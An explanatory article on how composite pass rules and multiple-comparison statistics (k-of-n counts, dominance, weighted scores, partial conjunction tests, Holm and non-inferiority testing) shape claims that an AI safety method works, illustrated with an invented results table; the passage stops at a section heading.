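# How composite pass criteria over several metrics shape claims that a safety method works

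## What it means for a method to pass on several metrics

AI safety methods are meant to make AI models do less harm, whether by changing how a model is trained, filtering its inputs, or monitoring its outputs. A paper that proposes such a method usually reports several metrics, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it resists attempts to trick it, and how useful it remains. Often some of these numbers rise while others fall. Saying that the method works therefore requires a pass rule, which turns results on several metrics into one verdict. Any claim that a method improves safety depends on such a rule, even if the paper leaves readers to guess what it is.

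A metric is a number that summarises a model's behaviour on a set of tests, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. The baseline is whatever the new method has to beat, most often the same model without the method. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations describes a controlled comparison as one that keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. Otherwise, a better score might only reflect an easier test or a longer run. Even in a controlled comparison, the claim is relative to the tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) equates "safer than its predecessor" with a better score on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

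### Why one metric is not enough

A model that refuses every request gives no harmful help but is useless. It scores 100% on a metric that counts refusals of harmful requests and zero on one that counts answers to harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, explains that the index scores both because such a model would rank first on refusals alone. The index averages the two rates, with more weight on refusals. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also asks evaluators to measure harmful compliance together with over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

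The same tension appears in milder form in ordinary training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the training examples, when they trained Meta's LLaMA model to follow instructions. The model became substantially safer, and standard benchmarks showed no significant loss of ability or helpfulness. But models trained on too much safety data began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. If the researchers had measured only harmfulness and standard benchmarks, they would have recorded a success and missed these refusals.

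Methods tend to be good at different things, which makes them harder to compare on several metrics. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) further trained one small language model with four methods that teach a model which answers people prefer (PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO). They compared the results on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers a sound alternative). DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO led on safety, and PPO struck the best balance between conciseness and proactivity. None of the four led on every metric, so deciding which is best requires a rule for combining the metrics. The safety score already depends on such a rule, because it combines three measures: how often the model answers harmful questions, how often it refuses harmless ones,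 and a broader judgement of harmlessness.

### The pass rules, applied to one table

Suppose a team tests an invented method on five metrics. Each is a percentage, and higher is better.

| Metric | Baseline | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Attacks resisted | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Truthful answers | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| Harmless requests answered | 95 | 88 | −7 |
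| General ability | 75 | 74 | −1 |

The common pass rules give these verdicts, with "better" taken for now to mean simply a higher number:

| Pass rule | What the method must do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of-n | Do better on at least one of the n metrics | Pass |
| k-of-n | Do better on at least k of the n metrics | Pass for 3-of-5, fail for 4-of-5 |
| All-of-n | Do better on every metric | Fail |
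| Dominance, or Pareto improvement | Do at least as well on every metric and better on at least one | Fail |
| Weighted score, equal weights | Have the higher average | Pass, 76 to 79 |
| Weighted score, half the weight on harmless requests | Have the higher average | Fail, 83.1 to 82.4 |
| Floor | Meet a minimum on one metric, whatever the others show; here, lose at most 5 points on harmless requests | Fail |

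The counting rules (any-of-n, k-of-n and all-of-n) depend only on the direction of each change, so a gain of 12 points on attacks counts the same as a gain of 1 point on truthfulness. If the share of harmless requests answered had dropped to 20%, the method would still pass 3-of-5, even though the assistant would be nearly useless.

Dominance differs from all-of-n only in how it treats ties. A method that improves one metric and leaves four unchanged dominates its baseline but fails all-of-5. Both criteria ignore the size of a loss, so a one-point drop in general ability would make the method here fail even if it still answered 95% of harmless requests.

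A weighted score takes the size of each change into account, but it requires an exchange rate between metrics. Equal weights treat a point on any metric as worth a point on any other, and give the baseline (80 + 60 + 70 + 95 + 75) / 5 = 76 and the method (90 + 72 + 71 + 88 + 74) / 5 = 79. If harmless requests carry half the weight and the other four metrics an eighth each, the baseline scores 95/2 + (80 + 60 + 70 + 75)/8 = 83.1 and the method scores lower, at 88/2 + (90 + 72 + 71 + 74)/8 = 82.4. More generally, suppose harmless requests have weight w and the other four metrics split the rest equally. Those four improve by 5.5 points on average while the score on harmless requests falls by 7, so the method's lead is 5.5 × (1 − w) − 7w. The lead reaches zero at w = 0.44, and near that value a small difference in how much a team cares about harmless requests determines whether it reports an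 improvement or a setback.

A floor prevents this kind of exchange for one metric. If the method may lose at most 5 points from the baseline's 95%, it must answer at least 90% of harmless requests. It answers 88%, so it fails however much it improves on attacks. Meeting a floor doesn't show that a method helps, because the unchanged baseline meets it too, so a floor must be paired with another rule. The result also depends on where the floor is set, since a team that allowed a loss of 10 points would pass the same method.

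The right verdict depends on what the model is for. A developer whose product faces constant attack might accept losing 7 points on harmless requests, but a clinic whose patients ask innocent questions about overdoses might not.

### Whether a difference is real, and whether it is enough

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. A pass rule combines two such questions. The first is whether each difference in the table is real or a chance result of the particular test questions. The second is whether the differences, if real, show that the method works.

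Statisticians usually use a p-value to judge whether a result could be due to chance. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), written for the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. For a safety method, the model normally assumes that the method has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at most 0.05.

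Suppose the team in the example put 1,000 questions to the baseline and another 1,000 to the new model for each metric. For truthful answers, at 70% against 71%, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is √(0.70 × 0.30/1000 + 0.71 × 0.29/1000), or about 2 points. The 1-point gap is half of that, which gives a p-value of about 0.62. If the method had no effect on truthfulness, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about six out of ten comparisons. The 7-point loss on harmless requests is more than five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

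So if "better" has to mean "significantly better", the method improves on only two metrics and no longer passes 3-of-5. If the team tested each model on 100,000 questions instead of 1,000, the same one-point gain in truthfulness would be highly significant, and the method would pass again. According to the Association's statement, significance does not measure the size or importance of an effect, so a k-of-n rule that counts significant results doesn't measure them either. Anyone writing a k-of-n rule therefore has to specify whether "better" means a higher number, a significantly higher number, or a number higher by some worthwhile amount.

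Running more prompts helps the team judge whether the differences are due to chance, but not whether a 10-point rise in refusals of harmful requests is worth a 7-point drop in answers to harmless ones.

### Choices that nobody notices making

When the pass rule is left open, the results can influence which rule is chosen. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) gave the general problem its usual name, researcher degrees of freedom. These are the decisions about collecting and analysing data that a study leaves open, such as which observations to exclude, which measures to combine and which conditions to compare. To show how much these decisions can distort results, the paper reports a real experiment with an impossible conclusion. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to a control song. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages,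 the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their own birth dates, than those who had not (p = 0.040).

The simplest of their simulations uses a pass rule over several metrics. A researcher measures two outcomes, correlated at 0.5, on which the treatment has no effect. The researcher tests each outcome and their average, and reports success if any of the three tests is significant. This raises the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to 9.5%. The rate rises to 60.7% when the researcher can also add participants after a first look at the data, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions.

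Simmons and colleagues insisted that such behaviour comes from real ambiguity about the best analysis and the wish to find something, not from malice. They later called running many analyses and reporting the significant ones "p-hacking", a label that sounds like an accusation. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) argues in *People are missing the point on Wansink* that this does harm, because critics may take honest researchers for cheats, and researchers who know they are not cheating may conclude that their work is fine.

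In *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013), the forking paths are the many defensible analyses a researcher might have made had the data looked different. A researcher can fix every choice before seeing the data, for instance through pre-registration, a dated public record of the plan. A researcher can also "fish", which means running many tests and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken think an intermediate case is common, in which the researcher runs only one test but the data influenced the choice of test. In their notation, T(y; φ) is the result of a test on data y under analytic choices φ. The problem arises when φ depends on y, which can happen without bad intent or a second analysis.

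One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a study that found women more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers replied to criticism that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a pattern in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fitted the theory. The study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each choice seemed natural to the researchers who made it, given their data.

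The team testing the invented safety method can also choose its pass criterion after seeing the results. It sees large gains and a moderate loss, so it reports the average, which seems a fair way to treat a trade-off. If the score on harmless requests had held at 95 while truthfulness and general ability each fell by 2 points, the team could have reported better refusals with the floor on harmless requests intact. If only the refusal of harmful requests had improved and nothing else had changed, dominance would have been the obvious claim. Each paper would contain one honest analysis, and its readers would have no way to see that different results could have led the team to use a different criterion.

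Gelman and Loken argue that researchers can fairly be criticised for analyses they never ran, though they grant that this is somewhat paradoxical. A p-value already depends on data that did not occur, because it is how often a procedure would give so extreme a result if there were no real effect, and the procedure includes whatever the researcher would have done with other data. They have more sympathy for a researcher who admits that other data would have led to a different paper but replies that a paper should report what was found. They argue that this position is consistent but requires giving up the p-value as an error rate.

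Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. Since a safety benchmark can include thousands of prompts, chance is less of a worry there than in small psychology studies. But the choice of rule still matters with large samples. In the invented table, the big gains and the big loss are all real at 1,000 questions, and the verdict still depends on the weights.

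AI evaluators also make choices that can affect the result before they apply a pass rule. They first choose which metrics to use. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models as of March 2024, and responds with a standard set of five. Evaluators also choose how to score each answer. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow data starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers commonly have a second model, the judge, grade each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and count it as misaligned if it scores below a threshold such as 30. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of answers with different judges, and with answers exactly on the threshold counted in or out. The misalignment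 rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In one case, the rate was either 26.87% or 42.00% depending only on how they counted answers on the threshold.

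## How often each pass rule accepts a method that does not work

Suppose a safety method has no effect on any of n metrics, and each metric gets a one-sided test that looks only for an improvement and has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the test results are independent, all n tests come out negative with probability 0.95ⁿ. An any-of-n rule therefore passes the useless method with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 22.6% for 5 metrics, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. Statisticians call this chance of at least one false positive the family-wise error rate.

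A k-of-n rule passes a useless method only if at least k of the n metrics give false positives. The chance of exactly j false positives in n independent tests is C(n, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j metrics from n. With five metrics, the chance of no false positives is 0.7738 and the chance of exactly one is 0.2036, so a 2-of-5 rule passes the useless method with probability 1 − 0.7738 − 0.2036, or 2.3%. A 3-of-5 rule passes it 0.12% of the time. Adding metrics without raising k removes much of this protection, since a 2-of-10 rule passes the method 8.6% of the time and a 2-of-20 rule passes it 26.4% of the time.

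These rates assume that "improved" means "significantly improved". If it only means a higher number, a useless method has a 50% chance of improving on each metric. If the five metrics are independent, it passes a 3-of-5 rule half the time (16 of 32 equally likely outcomes) and a 4-of-5 rule 18.75% of the time (6 of 32). More test questions don't help, because they shrink the typical difference without changing the chance that it is positive. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, report that some researchers who compare language software on many datasets count wins by raw scores and others by significant results. They argue that neither count is statistically valid.

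### When the metrics move together

Scores on different safety metrics are often correlated. For example, a model that happens to come out of training slightly more cautious may do better on every refusal metric. If five metrics always rise and fall together, they amount to a single test, and every rule from 1-of-5 to 5-of-5 passes a useless method 5% of the time. Correlation therefore makes any-of-n pass useless methods less often than the independent formula implies, and makes the stricter rules pass them more often.

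The table gives the chance that each rule passes a method with no effect. The figures for a correlation of 0.5 assume that each test result is the sum of two normally distributed random parts of equal variance, one shared by all five metrics and one specific to each metric.

| Rule | Independent metrics | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 16.6% | 5% |
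| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 5% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 0.16% | 5% |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, a moderate correlation between metrics multiplies the error rate by about 17, from 0.12% to about 2%. The rate is still low, but a team that quotes 0.12% for correlated metrics badly overstates its evidence.

Correlation also matters when the team only counts how many metrics went up. Each metric's change can be modeled as its own random part minus a random part shared by all five metrics, again with equal variance. A metric improves when its own part exceeds the shared one. All six parts come from the same distribution, so the shared part is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth, and every count of improvements from 0 to 5 has probability 1/6. A 3-of-5 rule still passes the useless method half the time, as it does with independent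 metrics, but the pass rate rises from 18.75% to 33.3% for a 4-of-5 rule and from 3.1% to 16.7% for a rule that requires all five.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found the same effect on an any-of-n rule in a simulation of four equally good models. Comparing the models in pairs takes six tests. If those tests were independent, at least one would give a false positive 26.5% of the time. In 2,000 simulated evaluations the rate was 19.2%, almost four times the nominal 5%. It was below 26.5% because tests that include the same model share the random error in that model's score.

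### When some of the improvements are real

The cases so far assume that the method has no effect on any metric. A 3-of-5 rule is more likely to wrongly pass a method that improves two metrics and passes a third by chance. Suppose two effects are real and so large that the tests almost always detect them. The rule then passes the method whenever any of the other three tests gives a false positive, which for independent metrics has probability 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. That is more than a hundred times the 0.12% for a method with no effect.

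An uncorrected k-of-n count has its highest false-pass rate when k − 1 effects are real, because one false positive among the remaining n − k + 1 metrics is then enough to pass. That rate is 18.5% for 2-of-5, 9.8% for 4-of-5 and 5% for all-of-5. The error matters less if the team claims only that the method does something, which is true, than if it claims that the method improves most of the metrics, which is false.

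The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller introduced a test for exactly this kind of claim in 2008, and Dror and colleagues brought it to language processing. A partial conjunction test takes as its null hypothesis that fewer than k of the n effects are real. To run the simplest version, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and multiply the k-th smallest by n − k + 1:

p for "at least k of n" = (n − k + 1) × p₍ₖ₎

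The multiplier n − k + 1 comes from the worst case, in which the method has a real effect on only k − 1 metrics. Any k small p-values must then include at least one from the n − k + 1 metrics that the method does not affect. The chance that at least one of those metrics has a p-value below 0.05/(n − k + 1) is at most 5%, however the metrics are correlated.

Take five metrics with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.090 and 0.400. Three are below 0.05, so an uncorrected 3-of-5 count passes the method. The partial conjunction test gives:

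| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 metric improved | 5 × 0.004 | 0.020 |
| At least 2 improved | 4 × 0.011 | 0.044 |
| At least 3 improved | 3 × 0.020 | 0.060 |
| At least 4 improved | 2 × 0.090 | 0.180 |
| All 5 improved | 1 × 0.400 | 0.400 |

The data support the claim that at least two metrics improved, but not that at least three did. For k = 1, the formula multiplies the smallest p-value by n, which is the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. For k = n, it leaves the largest p-value unchanged, so a team that requires every metric to improve needs no correction.

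A second version is more powerful if the metrics are independent. It uses Ronald Fisher's formula to combine all the p-values from the k-th smallest upwards, so it also draws on results that fall short of significance. For "at least three" in the example, it computes −2 × (ln 0.020 + ln 0.090 + ln 0.400) = 14.5 and compares this with a chi-squared distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.025. Under independence, the same data do support "at least three". But if the metrics are correlated, Fisher's version can report false effects far too often. In a simulation of 100 comparisons with no real effect, about two thirds of them correlated, Dror and colleagues found that it reported at least one effect 23.4% of the time. The Bonferroni version did so 4.6% of the time, and the uncorrected count 94.3%. Independence is hard to defend for safety metrics measured on the same trained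 model, so the Bonferroni version is the safer choice.

The correction can change published results considerably. Dror and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of two systems for judging whether a product review is positive, tested on 12 combinations of training and test products. Before correction, the newer system was significantly better in 10 combinations. Because the combinations shared test data, the appropriate test was the Bonferroni version, which supported only the claim that the newer system was better in at least 6. The seventh smallest p-value was 0.0119, and (12 − 7 + 1) × 0.0119 = 0.071, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

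Another of their examples shows why a k-of-n rule needs one-sided tests. They compared two systems that label words by part of speech, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, and reported that the uncorrected count gave 11 of 23 languages "with effect". In the published accuracies, MIMICK was ahead in only 4 of those 11 languages and behind in the other 7 (a count from their table, not a figure in the paper). Three of the six languages they list as MIMICK's wins after correction (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian) are losses. The p-values measured only whether the systems differed, and a k-of-n rule that counts such results will count significant harm as success.

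### Which improvements to believe

Passing "at least two of five" shows only how many metrics improved. Readers of a safety paper usually also want to know which ones, since refusing more harmful requests is not interchangeable with improving general ability. The Bonferroni correction tests each metric individually by comparing its p-value with 0.05/n, where n is the number of metrics. In the example, the threshold is 0.01, and only the metric with p = 0.004 passes.

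Sture Holm published a better procedure in 1979. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example, 0.004 is below 0.0100 and 0.011 is below 0.0125, but 0.020 is above 0.0167, so Holm's procedure identifies two metrics. This number always matches the number supported by the Bonferroni version of the partial conjunction test, because both make the same comparisons. Holm's procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the metrics are correlated, and it never identifies fewer metrics than the Bonferroni correction, so there is little reason to use the Bonferroni correction except simplicity.

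The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported improvements. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/n, and reports the i metrics with the smallest p-values. In the example, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third-smallest p-value, 0.020, is the largest that meets its threshold, 0.03, so the procedure reports three metrics.

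A list of three improvements from the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not justify claiming that at least three metrics improved. For the earlier method, with two large real effects and three null ones, the procedure reports a third metric if the smallest of the three null p-values is at most 0.03. This has probability 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%, and a few rarer patterns bring the total to 8.8%. Holm's procedure reports a third metric with probability 1 − (1 − 0.05/3)³ = 4.9%. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee still holds, because on average only 3% of the reported improvements are false. That is a reasonable standard for a team screening dozens of metrics for effects worth a second look, but a team that wants to claim its method "improves three of five safety metrics" needs Holm's procedure or the partial conjunction test.

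### What it costs to require every metric

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, works out the statistics of all-of-n rules using the example of someone buying upholstery fabric. The fabric must meet nine standards, including breaking strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each standard at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests, a procedure statisticians call an intersection-union test.

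A rule that requires the fabric to pass every test needs no correction for multiple testing. An unacceptable fabric misses at least one standard, and its chance of wrongly passing the test of that standard is at most 5%. The buyer accepts it only if it also passes the other eight tests, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is no higher. Berger also shows that this chance reaches 5% in the worst case, when the fabric just misses one standard and is excellent on the rest. Drug regulators use the same reasoning for trials that must succeed on every main outcome.

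But the rule also rejects many good methods. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose a method improves five independent metrics, and the test of each has 80% power, a common target in study design. All five tests succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the rule rejects about two out of three such methods. A positive correlation between the metrics raises the chance of passing, but never above 80%. To reach 80% overall with independent metrics, the team needs 95.6% power on each, which takes about 82% more test questions. Combining the tests differently would not recover much of the lost power. Berger cites a theorem by the statistician Erich Lehmann that, under certain conditions, the intersection-union test is the most powerful of all tests in which better results can never turn a pass into a fail.

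### Why "no significant loss" does not mean "no worse"

A team usually wants to show that its safety method makes a model refuse more harmful requests without making its other abilities worse, rather than that it improves everything. The team might test each of those other abilities for a loss, find no significant one, and declare them intact.

A method that does harm is more likely to pass a "no significant loss" criterion when the test is weak. Suppose a method really lowers general ability from 75% to 68%, and the team tests each model on 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100), or 6.4 points, so a loss must reach about 10.5 points to be significant in a one-sided test at 5%. The team has only a 29% chance of observing a loss that large. In the other 71% of cases, it can truthfully report no significant loss, and using fewer questions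 would raise that percentage.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the data, the team fixes a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as no worse. The team then has to reject the null hypothesis that the true loss is at least that large. To do this, it checks that the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the change is above minus the margin. In the invented table, general ability fell from 75 to 74. With 1,000 questions per model, the standard error is 1.95 points and the lower end is −1 − 1.645 × 1.95 = −4.2. If the margin is 3 points, the team has not shown that the method is no worse. With 10,000 questions per model, the lower end is −2.0, so the same drop passes the test.

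An equivalence test also rules out a meaningful gain. The team runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain that large, and both must succeed. This is another intersection-union test, so each half runs at 5% without correction. It is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) uses this test to reach one of three verdicts. With a margin of 0.02, fixed in advance, it calls two systems equivalent if the interval lies inside the margin, different if a test is significant after Holm's correction, and otherwise inconclusive. For some comparisons, the interval was so wide that even an observed difference of zero could not have shown equivalence at that margin, which readers could not have learned from a report of "no significant difference"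 alone.

A sensible pass criterion for many safety methods requires the method to improve at least k of the metrics it targets, judged by a partial conjunction test, and to be non-inferior on every metric the team wants to protect. Because the method must pass both parts, each can use the 5% level. But requiring non-inferiority on every protected metric can again reject a method that harms none of them. If a method leaves four protected metrics exactly unchanged at 75%, the margin is 3 points, and each model answers 1,000 questions per metric, the method passes each non-inferiority test only 46% of the time. If the metrics are independent, it passes all four less than 5% of the time, or 87% of the time with 5,000 questions per metric. If both models answer the same questions, the team can compare their answers question by question, which removes differences in difficulty and usually reduces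 the number of questions needed.

### Why one training run is not enough

The standard errors above measure how much a result would change with a different sample of questions, but not how much it would change if the team trained the model again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of the same method produce somewhat different models. This variation matters for a claim about a method, though not for a claim about one finished model, because other people will use the method in new training runs.

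Suppose a metric varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the method has no effect, and the team trains one model with it and one without. With 1,000 questions per model, sampling questions gives the difference between the models a standard error of about 2 points, so the team declares any gain above 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 points significant. But each training run also adds 2² to the variance of the difference, so the true standard error is √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.5 points and the false-positive rate is 17% instead of 5%.

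Adding questions makes this worse. With 100,000 questions per model, the standard error from questions is 0.2 points, so a gain of 0.33 points counts as significant. The two trained models still differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the false-positive rate rises to 45%. A significant result then correctly shows that one model is better than the other, but it gives almost no evidence about the method. A single lucky run can also raise several metrics at once, which makes them correlated even if they share no questions. Correcting for the number of metrics does not fix this, because every p-value going into the correction is already too small.

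The remedy is to train several models with the method and several without it, and treat each trained model as one observation. In this example, five runs on each side reduce the contribution of training luck from 2.8 points to 2 × √(2/5) = 1.3 points. A team with only one run on each side can still make a claim about that pair of models. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that machine-learning researchers have long complained that papers underreport variation between runs.

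Models that choose their words partly at random add a smaller source of variation, because they can answer the same question differently each time. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent observations makes the standard error too small. The paper's software instead resamples whole questions, with all their answers.

### The case against correcting

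Some statisticians and epidemiologists reject corrections for multiple tests. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argues first that a correction that prevents false positives also hides real effects. In the setting used here, if a test has 80% power at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction for five metrics reduces its power to 56%, and a correction for twenty reduces it to 37%. For a safety metric, missing a real effect may be a more serious error than a false positive, particularly if the effect is harmful.

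Rothman's second objection is that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas empirical science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Other critics add that the meaning of a result should not depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. One compares correction to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests for a patient and learns only that some results are abnormal.

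Andrew Frane replies in the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods* that the comparison fits a single overall test but not the Bonferroni correction, which supports a separate statement about each hypothesis. He also disputes that correction is relevant only if every null hypothesis is true. Bonferroni and many similar methods limit the family-wise error rate even when only some of the effects are real. This includes the method with two real effects out of five, which an uncorrected 3-of-5 count wrongly passes 14.3% of the time.

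Rothman's position is strongest for a paper that reports each metric as a separate finding and lets readers judge each one. It is much weaker for a pass rule. A team that declares success if any of 20 metrics improves is making one claim that depends on all 20 tests, and it will make that claim 64.2% of the time even if the method does nothing. This error rate comes from the team's decision rule and does not depend on what one believes about the laws of nature.

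Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to correction for different reasons. They doubt that any real intervention has an effect of exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives in the usual sense than about errors of sign, such as reporting a benefit where there is harm, and errors of magnitude, such as reporting a large effect where there is almost none. Instead of demanding smaller p-values, they fit a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards the common average, with noisier estimates pulled further. The difference between two effects, measured in standard errors, is then multiplied by 1/√(1 + σ²/τ²), where σ² is the variance from noise and τ² is the variance of the true effects. If the two variances are equal, a difference of 2.0 standard errors shrinks to 1.4.

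They tested this on simulated data modelled on a study of coaching for a school test in eight schools. The true effects differed little, and there were 28 pairs of schools to compare. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. Their proposal therefore doesn't support counting uncorrected significant results, because the model makes its own correction, which is strong where the effects look alike and weak where they clearly differ. They also accept a Bonferroni correction for a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, because the researcher had about 20 plausible comparisons to choose from and true differences of this kind are close to zero.

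Their approach treats the effects as draws from one distribution, with no reason in advance to expect one to be larger than another. This is plausible for ten test sets that all measure resistance to similar attacks, but not for refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, which a safety method tends to push in opposite directions. In the invented table the average change is +3 points, so a simple multilevel model would pull the 7-point loss on harmless requests towards a gain and make the method's main fault look smaller than the data show. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes from very different domains need a more complex model, though they still expect multilevel models to replace the classical corrections eventually. Until someone builds such a model for a given set of safety metrics, the partial conjunction test has the advantage of assuming nothing about how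 the effects are related.

### Current advice for evaluating models

Recent guides to the statistics of model evaluation recommend correcting for multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes recommends one overall test of whether any models differ, followed by corrected comparisons between pairs. Among six small language models that answered the same 1,497 questions, uncorrected tests found significant differences in 5 of 15 pairs, but only 3 remained significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance in a second, equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

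Chandrahas stresses that the correction must cover every comparison a team made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas reanalyses published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, and after Holm's correction 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o, at 89.9% against 89.1%. Taken alone, that lead would have been significant. Its standard error is √(0.899 × 0.101/14,042 + 0.891 × 0.109/14,042), or 0.37 points, so the 0.8-point lead is 2.2 standard errors and has a two-sided p-value of about 0.03 (calculated from the published scores). The corrected p-value in the paper is 0.065. By the same principle, a safety paper that tried 20 metrics and reports 5 should correct for all 20.

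Arawjo used simulations to compare many methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 test items, and recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure when tests are strongly correlated and there are at least 30 items. The procedure resamples the data to estimate how the tests are correlated and sets its thresholds accordingly, so it loses less power than the Bonferroni correction, which has to allow for the worst-case dependence between tests. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items.

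Arawjo also examined metrics that use a language model as the judge, as many safety metrics do. Researchers often defend such a judge by showing that its scores agree closely with human ratings. In simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, most measures of agreement did not reliably show whether a judge would avoid false positives. The risk of a false positive was highest at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", and returned to the nominal level only above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias in favour of one system becomes statistically significant. Arawjo proposes having people rate a random sample of the answers, using their ratings to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting every estimate and p-value for that bias before counting how many metrics improved.

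## Why dominance, majority and weighted scores can disagree

Even if every score were exact, the pass rules could still give opposite verdicts on the same table. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives eight AI models' scores on a safety benchmark with four categories of risk, where 1 is the best possible score. The top two models were Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5:

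| Category of risk | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Content safety | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Societal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Legal and rights-related | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Claude leads in two categories, GPT-5 leads in one, and they tie in the fourth, so neither model dominates the other, but Claude wins more categories. GPT-5 has the higher average because its lead of 0.17 on system risks outweighs Claude's leads of 0.05 and 0.02.

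### Dominance often gives no verdict

Dominance is hard to dispute because it requires no weights or common scale, but often neither of two methods dominates the other. Suppose two methods are equally good, the n metrics are independent, and there are no ties. The new method then has an even chance of beating the old one on each metric, and a 1/2ⁿ chance of beating it on all n. The chance that either method dominates is twice that, which is 25% for three metrics, 6.25% for five and 0.2% for ten. Adding metrics therefore makes dominance less likely, even if the metrics are well chosen.

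Real metrics are usually correlated, and real models often differ widely in quality. Among the eight models in the Institute's table, one model dominates the other in 23 of the 28 pairs (counted from the published scores). If the models were equally good and the categories independent, the expected number would be 28/8, or 3.5. But the five pairs in which neither model dominates include the two best models, and in four of the five the averages differ by 0.08 or less. Dominance works well for telling strong models from weak ones, but a new safety method usually has to beat the same model without the method, which is a much closer comparison.

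### Majority can run in a circle

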